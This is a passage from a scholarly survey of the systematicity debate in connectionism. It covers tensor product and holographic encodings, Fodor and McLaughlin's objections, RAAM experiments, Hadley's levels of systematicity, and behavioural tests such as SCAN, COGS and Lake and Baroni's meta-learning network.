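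This compression loses information. Two fillers of three numbers each contain six numbers, and no procedure can recover six arbitrary numbers from three. Plate's decoding step therefore recovers only a noisy version of a filler. A "clean-up memory", which stores all the known fillers, then replaces the noisy version with the known filler it most resembles.

Decoding (2, 1, 3) means taking the dot product of the role (0, 1, 1) with each rotation of the code: (2, 1, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1). The result, (4, 5, 3), is a noisy version of the original filler. If the clean-up memory contains (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), their dot products with the noisy vector are 14, 11 and 11, so the memory returns (1, 2, 0), which is correct. Real systems use random vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Unrelated vectors of that length are almost at right angles, so the right match stands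 out much more clearly.

The clean-up memory works well for words, since a speaker knows a limited number of them, but less well for clauses. Someone who hears a clause for the first time has no stored copy to match it against, so the decoder has to work on the noisy version, and the noise grows with each level of nesting. A fixed-size encoding therefore doesn't allow unlimited nesting, although people also lose track of deeply nested sentences.

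Plate's method belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures, whose main members all compress the tensor product in some way. Ross Gayler's version multiplies two vectors number by number, which amounts to keeping one diagonal of the table and discarding everything else. Pentti Kanerva's binary version does the same thing if one writes its 0s and 1s as 1s and −1s. Adding up diagonals and discarding entries are both linear operations, so it makes no difference whether one compresses each binding and then adds them or adds the full tables and then compresses the total. The code for a whole sentence is therefore a linear transformation of its tensor product. (Kanerva's scheme also rounds the total back to binary numbers, and that step is not linear.)

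McCoy and colleagues look for tensor products inside trained networks and allow for a linear transformation of them. Their formula is W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where W is a matrix that resizes the sum and mixes its entries, and b is a fixed vector. A good fit would not show whether a network used full tensor products or a compressed version of them.

In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith think the noise is a point in favour of these schemes as theories of the mind. People make more errors as structures get more complex, rather than performing perfectly up to some limit and then failing completely. A classical theory describes an ideal ability and explains the errors by the brain's limitations, whereas in a compressed scheme the errors follow from the theory itself.

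Stewart and Eliasmith also compare how many neurons different models need. A model called LISA has a separate group of neurons for every proposition. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, it would need 2,000 × 4,000 × 4,000 = 32 billion groups just for simple sentences, and the brain has only about 100 billion neurons. This is a strong argument against LISA but a weaker one against separately present constituents, because the "neural blackboard" model also has separate parts but needs far fewer neurons by reusing a limited set of slots. They estimate that it needs about 800 million neurons. They still consider this implausibly many, and they doubt that the brain has the dense wiring the model requires.

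### Constituents that change with context

Smolensky thought that mental constituents could vary with context rather than behaving like words. In his best-known example, from the late 1980s, a network represents a cup of coffee by features such as an upright container, a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the features of an empty cup leaves the hot liquid, the burnt smell and the brown liquid touching porcelain, which together can count as the representation of coffee. But doing the same with a can of coffee might leave brown granules touching metal. The network therefore represents coffee with a family of overlapping patterns that depend on the context, not with a single pattern. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) accordingly describes the states of such networks as only approximately sums of vectors for concepts.

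Fodor and McLaughlin objected that constituents like these can't explain systematicity. On the classical account, someone who can think about coffee in a cup can also think about coffee in a can because both thoughts contain the same symbol for coffee. If the thoughts instead contain different patterns that only resemble each other, having one thought doesn't guarantee being able to have the other. Smolensky's example may be a good account of how people picture coffee, but it gives up the shared symbol that the classical account uses to explain systematicity.

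The tensor product answers the challenge better because it uses the same vector for John, (2, 1), in both roles. The matrix for John as subject has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the matrix for John as object has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). The matrices differ, but every column in both is John's vector or its negative. They therefore share more than a label, unlike the features "John-subject" and "John-object".

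### Can absent constituents cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection to tensor products, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work* (1990, reprinted 1991), is that the constituents are absent and so can't cause anything. In a classical machine, the symbol for John is a physical object that can have effects. But when the matrix for "John loves Mary" is active, no group of units is in the state (2, 1), which is John's vector. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the network's operations can't be sensitive to the sentence's structure. Aydede reports a related charge, that Smolensky confuses having constituents with merely representing them, as a written description of a bicycle represents wheels.

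Tetzlaff's (2006) dissertation *Bee-ing There*, which defends the classical side, illustrates the worry with a network that goes from the pattern (1, 2, 3, 4) to the pattern (5, 6, 7, 8). The first pattern might mean that if there's smoke there's fire, and the second that if there's no fire there's no smoke. But only the activations of individual units and the strengths of their connections cause the change, and nothing in the process operates on a symbol for smoke or fire.

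This is true, but the structure can still have an effect. If John loves Bill instead of Mary, and Bill's vector is (0, 4), the matrix has rows (2, 2) and (5, −3), so all four activations change. Unbinding the subject still gives (2, 1), because the unbinding vector takes half the sum of each row. These sums are still 4 and 2, since they depend only on who the subject is.

John's contribution is therefore a physical property of the whole pattern, and it affects the output though it is not a separate object. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that a tensor product network has no token of "John" to act on other things. But the classical theory also says that symbols have their effects through their physical properties, and Fodor and McLaughlin give no good reason why those properties must belong to separable pieces.

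They also object that a vector has no unique breakdown into parts. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2) is John as subject plus Mary as object, but it is also the filler (3, 4) in the role (1, 0) plus the filler (1, −2) in the role (0, 1).

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the string "Jack loves Jill" doesn't determine how it divides into parts either, since it could be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system finds the words because it was designed or evolved to treat spaces as boundaries. A tensor product network similarly finds the fillers because its wiring implements the right unbinding vectors. The reply effectively counters the claim that only classical codes have a definite structure, but it makes the structure of a tensor product depend partly on the network that uses it.

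### Explaining without causing

Smolensky's own reply, published in 1995, concedes more to Fodor and McLaughlin. He argues that a network's vectors encode classical trees, and that these trees explain why the network's units and connections compute the function they do, even though only the units and connections cause its behaviour.

An earlier model, which Smolensky built with Mary Riley, shows what such an explanation might look like. The network answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Each of its many units stands for a permissible combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance, and the network settles on the answer that fits these combinations best. It has no rule for Ohm's law, but its answers provably satisfy the laws of the circuit if the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time.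 When the information it receives is contradictory, its answers violate as few of the laws as possible. Smolensky compares the laws to Newtonian physics, which describes large objects very accurately even though they are quantum systems.

Fodor (1997) was unpersuaded, and maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, gave what he called a partial reply because he lacked space to discuss everything Smolensky had raised. The circuit model shows why they might remain dissatisfied. Ohm's law accurately describes what the network does, but the network obeys the law because its designers built the right combinations into its connections. Similarly, a tree may describe a network's behaviour perfectly without explaining how the network came to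 have connections that fit the tree.

Guarini defends another of Smolensky's claims, that such networks do not merely implement a symbol system. On his definition, a network implements a symbolic theory only if the theory gives a complete and precise account of how the network changes from one state to the next. Pascal gives such an account of a computer running a Pascal program. But for a network with nonlinear units and distributed codes, only a description of the individual units is complete, and an account in terms of representations is approximate.

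Fodor and McLaughlin answer that the greater precision of quantum mechanics does not discredit chemistry. Guarini thinks this misses the point. If two networks had hardware that never failed, and one ran a classical program while the other worked as Smolensky describes, the symbolic account would be exact for the first but still only approximate for the second.

This distinction is sound, but it is in some tension with the mathematics. Smolensky proves that a network can recover every filler, shorten any list or take the left branch of any tree, but the proofs assume independent roles and linear operations. Under those conditions the symbolic description is exact, and by Guarini's own test the network could count as implementing it. Guarini avoids this conclusion only by adding that classical systems must have separately present constituents. When a network is nonlinear or overloaded, the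 symbolic description is no longer exact. The network is then more of an alternative to a symbol system, but the proofs no longer guarantee that it handles structure correctly.

### Is systematicity built in?

Fodor and McLaughlin also thought tensor products did not meet their demand for a law. In a passage Guarini quotes, they grant that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but they say he could equally well wire one to represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

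Guarini replies that they have shifted from tensor product networks to connectionist networks in general. Such networks may neither guarantee systematicity nor rule it out, but this is not very informative, because they have little in common beyond running in parallel. The fair comparison is between a symbol system and a tensor product network. A network that has vectors for John, loving and Mary, vectors for the roles, and a circuit that multiplies any filler by any role can represent "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary", and preventing this would take extra machinery. Hadley likewise argues that some connectionist systems are systematic with as much necessity as classical systems are.

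Classical systems and networks of this kind are both systematic by default, and Aizawa's complaint about special assumptions applies to both. Tetzlaff still thinks the classical explanation is better, because these networks rely on constituents that are not separately present. But the example of John and Bill shows that a circuit can respond to such constituents reliably and in a general way.

### What a construction can prove

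Tensor products allow operations that apply to every structure of a given form without keeping each structure's parts separate. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody had such a mechanism, and this proven example is enough to refute the claim that one is impossible.

The tensor product construction is much weaker evidence about what networks, or brains, actually do. In the applications that Smolensky describes as most immediate, the person training the network converts the sentences into tensor products beforehand, and the network learns only to turn one code into another. Smolensky warns that a generous enough choice of representation can solve most of a problem in advance. He also thought that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for networks to find good representations of language by themselves, although he expected that explaining a network that did so would require this kind of mathematics.

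McCoy and colleagues have since reported tensor product structure in trained networks that were not designed to have it. In 1990, however, the most direct way to find out whether a network could learn a compressed code for trees was to train a small network and examine the result.

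## Experiments with small networks: recursive auto-associative memory

In the late 1980s Jordan Pollack designed a network he called recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM. It learns to compress a tree of words into a fixed-size vector and to reconstruct the tree from that vector. The designer supplies the vectors for words, but the network learns the vectors for phrases and sentences.

An auto-associative network has to reproduce its input as its output. This would be easy if every number could pass straight through, so the network has a middle layer that is smaller than the input. For trees that divide in two at each branching point, the input layer might have a left group and a right group of ten units each, the middle layer ten units, and the output layer two groups of ten again. The connections from the input to the middle layer form the encoder, and those from the middle layer to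 the output form the decoder. Voegtlin and Dominey (2005), in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, write the encoder's step as:

w = h(L·l + R·r)

Here l and r are the vectors for the left and right branches, L and R are matrices of connection weights, and h maps each number into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Training repeatedly compares the output with the input and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

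Since w is the same size as l and r, it can itself be a branch of a larger tree. The network encodes and decodes ((John loves) Mary) as follows:

1. The vectors for "John" and "loves" go into the left and right input groups. The encoder turns these twenty numbers into ten, which represent "John loves".
2. The vector for "John loves" goes into the left group and the vector for "Mary" into the right. The encoder again produces ten numbers, which represent the whole sentence.
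3. To decode the sentence, its vector goes onto the middle layer. The decoder produces approximately "John loves" on the left and "Mary" on the right.
4. The right-hand vector matches a known word, so decoding stops there. The left-hand vector matches no word, so it goes back onto the middle layer, and the decoder produces "John" and "loves".

The procedure needs a test for when to stop. Voegtlin and Dominey measure the distance between each output and the vector of every known word, and count the output as a word if it is close enough to one of them. If the threshold is too loose, "John loves" may be counted as a single word. If it is too strict, a slightly inaccurate "Mary" will be treated as a phrase, and the decoder will go on splitting it, perhaps forever. Other researchers have added a unit that marks whether a vector stands for a word.

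Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, built a small RAAM that encoded the eight possible three-letter sequences of A and B, adding one letter at a time. Its middle layer had only two units, so each code was a pair of numbers that could be plotted as a point on a plane. A sloping line divided the codes by their last letter, which was B if the second number was less than 1.78 times the first minus 0.801. A horizontal line divided them by their middle letter, which was B if the second number was above 0.30. A code of (0.8, 0.35), for example, would stand for a sequence ending in BB. The second number helps determine both letters, and neither number by itself represents the last letter. Two units were not quite enough to encode all eight sequences correctly, and the network got the first letter of BBB and BAB wrong.

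Pollack also tested whether RAAM could encode trees outside its training set. He trained a network that encoded each tree as ten numbers, using seven phrases built from five word classes such as noun and verb. These phrases contained 15 different trees, counting the smaller phrases inside them. The network could then encode and decode 31 other trees, 12 of them ungrammatical. Voegtlin and Dominey do not count the ungrammatical ones as failures, since the challenge was to represent new structures. But 31 is very few, given how many trees five word classes can form.

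In another experiment, Pollack trained a network on 13 sentences, such as "Pat knew John loved Mary". The network could represent every sentence of the form "x loved y" with John, Mary, Pat or "man" in either place. This is the kind of systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, but Pollack's word codes included units that marked a word as a human, a thing or a verb. When Voegtlin and Dominey trained a standard RAAM with codes that did not mark these categories, it could represent only half of these sentences.

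### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers used RAAM to test Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can't be sensitive to constituents that aren't present. Decoding is sensitive to structure, but Chalmers did not think this was enough, because a network that always had to extract the words before doing anything else would essentially be implementing a symbol system. He therefore looked for an operation that worked directly on the codes.

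His sentences used five names and five verbs, which gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each branching point in the trees had three branches, and each word had a code of 13 numbers. The RAAM therefore had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units, and it compressed even a five-word passive sentence into 13 numbers.

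Chalmers first trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences, until it could encode and decode every one. He then trained a second network, with three layers of 13 units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart without ever receiving the separate words. He trained this network on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the RAAM to decode its outputs. All 50 were correct, and a network for the reverse transformation did equally well. A look-up table of the 75 training pairs would have done no better than chance on new sentences, so the network must have learned something general about the codes. Chalmers did not offer this as a model of how people learn, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

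The test sentences were new to the transformation network but not to the RAAM, which had practised encoding and decoding all of them. According to Hammerton's *Exploiting Holistic Computation* (1998), Chalmers also trained a RAAM on only 80 sentences and tested it on 80 others. It made errors on 13 of these, an accuracy of about 84%. The mistakes in turning new sentences into passives arose in encoding and decoding, not in the transformation itself. The network that operated on the codes therefore generalised better than the network that made them. A theory of systematic thought must explain both kinds of generalisation, because a mind must form a thought before it can transform it.

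### Did Chalmers's codes have separate parts?

Chalmers believed that his codes contained no explicit tokens of the words. In 1994 Imre Balogh tested this by setting one unit of a code at a time to zero and then decoding the result. Zeroing a unit would slightly damage every word if each word were spread evenly over all 13 units, but would damage only one word if each word had its own units.

Hammerton reports that the damage varied considerably from word to word. On further analysis, Balogh found a group of units for each position in the tree and a separate unit that showed whether the sentence was active or passive, with only a little overlap. He could edit the codes directly, much as one edits a symbol structure. He concluded that the transformation network was probably not performing a holistic operation, which would transform a whole encoded structure in a single step.

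Hammerton replies that Balogh confused the operation with the representation. Hammerton defines an operation as holistic if it acts on all the constituents at once without having to search for them. Chalmers's network did this even if each word had its own units. But by this definition, holistic operations are not unique to neural networks, since a parallel computer with one processor per list item could rearrange the whole list in one step.

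Hammerton's point about the operation is fair, but it does not make the experiment a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, since Balogh's analysis suggests that the constituents were more or less present. But they would be classical constituents only if "John" had the same pattern in the subject's units as in the object's.

Other RAAMs may have less separable codes. Hammerton suggests that Chalmers's task was simple enough to allow a separated solution, and that harder tasks might not allow one. Chrisman trained sequential RAAMs to translate simple English sentences into Spanish and looked for units with specific functions. He found only a slight tendency toward such units, within small groups of closely related sentences.

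### Reading and changing whole codes

Blank and colleagues tried a wider range of operations on two- and three-word sentences, such as "tarzan swing" and "rhino eat meat". They used 15 nouns and 11 verbs, gave each word its own input unit, and encoded each sentence as 30 numbers. After training on 100 sentences, their RAAM encoded and decoded all of them and 80 of 100 new ones. In 15 of the 20 failures, the decoder produced the right words, but too weakly to count. In the other five, it produced a wrong word, usually of the same grammatical type.

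The network did much worse on 20 ungrammatical strings, such as "berries chase meat", and decoded only 35% of them. It had learned to exploit the regularities of its training sentences. Functional compositionality requires general procedures, but the network's procedures were reliable only for structures much like the ones in training.

Blank and colleagues then trained other networks that took the codes as input. One detected whether a sentence mentioned an aggressive animal. It classified 85% of the 100 sentences that were new to both it and the RAAM correctly. Another produced all the words of a sentence at once, rather than one at a time. They trained it on 50 codes and tested it on 50 others, all for sentences the RAAM had trained on. It filled 121 of the 150 word positions correctly, or 81%, counting the empty third position in two-word sentences. The 29 errors could have fallen in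 as few as 10 sentences or as many as 29, so between 21 and 40 of the 50 sentences were entirely correct.

A third network turned sentences of the form "X chase Y" into "Y flee X". Blank and colleagues first trained a new RAAM on 150 sentences, including 20 such pairs. They then trained the transformation network on 16 of the pairs. It succeeded on the remaining four and on three of four pairs that were also new to the RAAM. Its one mistake was to turn "junglebeast chase chimp" into "chimp flee cheetah". The result shows that such an operation is possible, but eight test sentences are too few to judge how reliable it is.

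In the most revealing experiment, Blank and colleagues trained a network to detect sentences whose subject and object were the same, such as "bigfoot see bigfoot". It could do this with new combinations of nouns and verbs from such sentences. But no training sentence had used "tarzan" or "jane" twice, and the network answered "no" to every sentence like "tarzan see tarzan". Blank and colleagues suspected it had found no strong relation between a word's representations as subject and as object. If so, these representations have the defect that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in "John-subject" and "John-object". Blank and colleagues thought a richer grammar with deeper trees might force a RAAM to develop similar representations for the same word in different positions.

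### How much depends on the word codes?

Hammerton tried to repeat Chalmers's experiment with a sequential RAAM, which other researchers had reported to be easier to train. Even with 39 middle units, three times as many as Chalmers used, it never learned all 130 training sentences. The best version encoded and decoded 85% of them correctly, and 88% of 120 new ones. Hammerton proved that suitable weights exist for networks with 20 or more middle units, so the problem was in finding them through training.

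Accurate decoding also didn't guarantee that a network could use a code. Hammerton trained transformation networks on the codes from several of these RAAMs. The codes from the most accurate RAAM gave the worst results, with more than one additional wrong word per test sentence. A transformation network trained on codes from a less accurate RAAM eventually made no additional errors.

The choice of word codes had a large effect on accuracy. In Chalmers's scheme, one of the 13 numbers marks a word as a noun or a verb and another identifies the particular word. When Hammerton used codes that identified only the word, the best network's accuracy fell to 50% on both old and new sentences.

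Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, argue that the limited generalisation in Chalmers's experiment was due to the word codes, not RAAM's architecture. They gave the words distributed codes that captured different characteristics of nouns and verbs. They trained on about 30% of the sentences and achieved 100% generalisation on Chalmers's original task.

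These experiments are good evidence that a RAAM can encode new sentences reliably, but weaker evidence that it can discover for itself which words are interchangeable. If the designer gives all the names similar codes, the network treats them alike from the start, and what it learns about "John" will carry over to "Michael". The experiments don't show where a network's categories would come from without a designer.

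### Words in new positions

In 1994 Robert Hadley asked how much generalisation such experiments had really shown. He distinguished three levels of systematicity by comparing the sentences a network can handle with the ones in its training:

- **Weak:** the network handles new sentences, but each word has already appeared in training in the position it now occupies.
- **Quasi-systematicity:** the network also handles new sentences with clauses inside them, but each word in such a clause has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.
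- **Strong:** the network handles new simple and embedded sentences with words in positions they never occupied in training.

A strongly systematic network trained on sentences with "Mary" only as an object could therefore process "Mary loves John" correctly. Hadley examined six models, including those of Pollack, Chalmers and Smolensky, and found no clear demonstration of strong systematicity in any of them. One reason was that the training sets probably contained the words in all positions. This is almost certain for the transformation network in Chalmers's experiment. The chance that a given name out of five is never the subject in 75 randomly chosen active sentences is less than one in ten million.

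Steven Phillips argued that two widely used kinds of network, feedforward and simple recurrent networks, are not systematic if each word has a single unit of its own. For example, suppose a network has separate input units for each position, and the unit for "Mary as subject" is never active during training. Standard training then leaves that unit's outgoing connections at their random starting values, whatever the network learns about "John" as subject. Giving the words similar codes avoids the problem, because "Mary" then activates some of the same units as "John". Phillips concluded that connectionists must either build networks that are systematic without the help of similar codes or justify their choice of codes.

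One reply came from Niklasson and van Gelder, who in 1994 used a RAAM to encode logical formulas and trained a second network to turn "if p then q" into the equivalent "not p, or q". They reported that this worked even for formulas containing a symbol absent from the training examples. This is a more demanding test than Chalmers's, but it raises Phillips's question again, since a network can handle an unfamiliar symbol correctly only if its code resembles the codes of familiar symbols. Niklasson and Mikael Bodén later added a separate network that learned the word codes from the contexts in which words occurred, so the designer no longer had to supply the resemblances. In another study, they found that RAAM codes preserved the shape of a tree but often lost constituents deep inside it.

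### Linear RAAM

Voegtlin and Dominey kept the word codes simple and changed the network instead. They removed the squeezing function h, so that the encoder just computes L·l + R·r. The code for ((John loves) Mary) is then:

L·L·John + L·R·loves + R·Mary

The network multiplies each word's vector by a matrix that depends only on the word's position, then adds the products. The code is therefore a linear transformation of a tensor product, like the holographic codes described earlier, except that training determines the transformation. The learning rule keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. During decoding, the stopping test restores lost detail by replacing an approximate word with the known word it matches.

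With Pollack's seven training phrases and ten-number codes, the linear network could represent 1,989 phrases, compared with 122 for a standard RAAM. With 14 training phrases, the figures were 15,988 and 160. The linear network could represent a phrase of 46 words, although none of its training phrases had more than six. With longer training, the standard RAAM could eventually represent only the 15 trees it had been trained on, but this did not happen to the linear network.

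Callan and Palmer-Brown built a linear version of recursive auto-associative memory in 1997, and Hammerton reports that it achieved 100% generalisation on Chalmers's task. But Voegtlin and Dominey point out that its codes were as large as needed to keep all the information, so it did not really compress anything.

They also worked out how their own network generalises. When they required almost perfect decoding, every new phrase it could represent was the result of adding and subtracting training phrases. For example, "man loved Pat" equals "John loved Pat" minus "John loved Mary" plus "man loved Mary". The "kick the bucket" example for tensor products uses the same arithmetic.

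But no such sum can put a word in a position it never occupied in training. "Meat" was never the agent in the training sentences, so the network never learned to represent "meat loved John". Voegtlin and Dominey see this as respect for word order, but it also means that the network is not strongly systematic. They concede that a linear RAAM trained on "John loves the girl" would probably not be able to represent "the girl loves John" without first being trained on other sentences in which "John" and "the girl" each appear as both subject and object.

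Voegtlin and Dominey defend the network by citing Michael Tomasello's finding that children between 15 and 24 months use most verbs in only one or two patterns. The linear RAAM similarly learned to recombine nouns with a familiar verb before it used them with other verbs. The comparison suggests that people may not be fully systematic from the start, but it is not exact. The children's limitation was specific to verbs, as they acknowledge, while the network's applied equally to nouns. The comparison also does not explain how adults come to use a new noun in any position.

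Sentence transformations are still a useful test for much larger networks. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on these transformations had only a limited ability to combine them in new ways.

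## Behavioural tests: do networks handle new combinations?

In a behavioural test of systematicity, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on combinations it hasn't seen. Passing rules out simple memorisation of whole sentences, but the network might have used some other shortcut, so success alone is weak evidence of compositional structure.

Vegner and colleagues explain when systematic behaviour is evidence of systematic representations. If a network could pass a test by unsystematic means, neither passing nor failing is evidence about its representations. If a network passes a test that only a systematic network could pass, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that its representations have structure. Researchers would still have to look inside the network to confirm this, and if they found no structure, they would have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's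 challenge. If the network fails such a test, it may lack structured representations, or it may have them and not use them.

### Two popular tests

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions (WALK WALK). In one version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the network must then translate longer commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

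In another test, COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some items put a known word in a new position, such as "hedgehog" as an object after training that used it only as a subject. Others put a known type of phrase in a new position. The training data include sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, and the test includes sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where a similar phrase is the subject. These items require what Hadley named strong systematicity.

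Early networks did poorly, especially with phrases in new positions, partly because of flaws in the tests. ReCOGS, a later version of COGS, changed how the formulas are written without changing what they mean, and Vegner and colleagues report that the same networks then did much better on new structures. They also cite an argument that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score on SCAN.

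How well transformers handle new combinations also depends on how varied their training sentences are. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that COGS has many different words but few ways of building a phrase. When they added more kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, small transformers got better at using familiar phrases in new positions. This is good evidence that transformers are not inherently incapable of this kind of generalisation.

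A test can also be too easy. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained small transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest solved 79.6% of new puzzles generated in much the same way as the training puzzles, but only 55.3% of a set that included many puzzles whose moves partly cancelled each other's effects. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training.

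### Lake and Baroni's artificial languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a standard transformer and changed only its training. It practised on 100,000 small artificial languages instead of one, so that it would learn how to pick up a new language from a few examples, an approach called meta-learning.

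Each language translates made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Four words stand for single colours, and three are functions that act on the words around them. In the language that Lake and Baroni also taught to people, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue, and the functions are:

- "fep" (thrice) repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" (surround) puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
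- "kiki" (after) swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

Functions can be combined. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the first three words give green red green, and "kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" in front, which gives blue green red green.

The network receives 14 example translations and a new query as one input, and has to answer without further changes to its weights. The examples show the fourth colour word, "zup", only by itself, so any query that uses "zup" with a function requires a combination that the examples do not contain.

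Twenty-five people attempted the task and gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of Lake and Baroni's networks scored 100% when it gave its single best answer to each query, and 82.4% when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. On SCAN, an ordinarily trained transformer got 99% of the "jump" commands wrong, and a similar meta-learning method reduced this to 0.2%.

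The networks also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into a single circle, as if none of the words were functions. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training data at about the rate people made them. They trained another version, which they called "algebraic", only on correct answers.

They also reported that their networks got every item wrong in the SCAN test with longer outputs and in the COGS tests with new sentence structures. They concluded that meta-learning works only when a new language resembles the ones the network has practised on.

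### New queries for the same network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the algebraic version on languages with the same three functions. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples and changed only the query, then tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. Of 100 random queries, the network got 51 right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One query amounts to "red surround blue after blue thrice". The examples show the word for blue only by itself. The correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red, which the network gave 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fit a different way of grouping the words, so counting those as correct would raise its score to 70%.

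Yet the network succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which was one of Lake and Baroni's own queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Ann". The comparison is slightly unfair, since the answer to the all-blue query is six blue circles however one groups the words, so a network that got the order wrong would still answer correctly. For the same reason, Lake and Baroni's query was a poor test of whether the network had learned the order.

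Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples. On the query above, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a systematic learner would treat them alike.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one response from Lake or Baroni. Lake privately suggested shuffling the order of the examples, in case the original order was unusually difficult. Shuffling raised the lenient score from 70% to 86%, but strict accuracy still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the effect of the order as a further sign of unsystematic behaviour, since the examples contain the same information in any order.

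The network had even more trouble with output lengths that were missing from its training. Every function in the training languages produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a function that repeats a colour nine times or one that gives it just once. It failed even when the query was identical to one of the examples, so that it only had to copy the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any functions that produce four circles. It could not reliably handle those functions, although its training included shorter and longer outputs.

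Lake and Baroni's stated limit covers the failures on lengths outside the training range, but not the 49 queries that the network got wrong at least some of the time. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found another failure that this limit does not cover. They retrained the transformer, and it then answered 95.2% of new queries correctly on Lake and Baroni's standard set of 200 validation languages. But 178 of those languages used a combination of function types that had occurred in training, so a high score mostly showed that the network could attach new words to familiar patterns.

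Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network a language with one function that reverses the order of its two arguments and another that keeps it. Some queries chained three functions in the order reverse, keep, reverse. When they split such a query into two steps and asked about each separately, the network got both right 98.8% of the time, but it never got the whole query right. About 80% of its answers to the whole query matched the result of three reversals in a row. The lengths and function types were all within the training range. Lake and Baroni's own algebraic network showed the same pattern.

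This is the strongest behavioural evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, because the network had everything it needed except the ability to combine the steps. More practice might fix this particular chain, but Willkomm and colleagues object that the network would then have learned one more pattern rather than how to derive it. They note a similar dependence on practice in *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which extended meta-learning to abstract spatial puzzles. Removing two-step combinations from the training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%.

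### Are people any more systematic?

One reply to the critics is that people do not meet the same standard either. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks are about as compositional as people when both are judged by the same tests. People rely on rules of thumb, and knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. The paper predates Goodale and Mascarenhas's critique, so it does not address their results.

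Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a person can have a systematic ability and still make mistakes when using it. Someone with a bad experience of a man called Bill might react differently to a sentence about him, but this isn't evidence that they can't understand it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about the underlying ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the network that failed was the algebraic one, which Lake and Baroni seem to treat as a model of that ability.

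The distinction is reasonable, but defenders of networks can use it too. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures on long inputs may reflect limited memory, as they do in people. Limited memory does not explain why a network can repeat a colour eight times but not once.

The comparison also lacks human data. Lake and Baroni did not give people the new queries, and Willkomm and colleagues say that human performance on their chains is unknown. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. This is hard to doubt for the simplest cases, since a person who can learn words for "three times" and "five times" from a few examples can surely learn one for "four times". Even a network that behaved perfectly would not satisfy them, because they also want its behaviour explained.

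### Large language models

In 2023, Lake and Baroni also tried their task on GPT-4, which scored 58%. That score doesn't show what current models can do. In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab wrote in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that models able to solve superhuman tasks are still unreliable at solving unfamiliar problems by combining familiar ones.

Their remedy is a better "harness", the software that surrounds a model and controls what it sees at each step. They trained an open model from 2025 on short tasks, such as answering questions about documents. In one type of harness, the model writes code that divides a long document into pieces and sends them to separate copies of the model. With this harness, training on short tasks carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model alone improved less. But using such a harness makes behaviour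 an even less direct guide to a network's representations, because ordinary code does some of the combining.

Griffiths and colleagues are more favourable to language models, pointing out that they can combine ideas unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. Even GPT-2, a much older model, produced sentences with new grammatical structures: about 67% of its sentences had a structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

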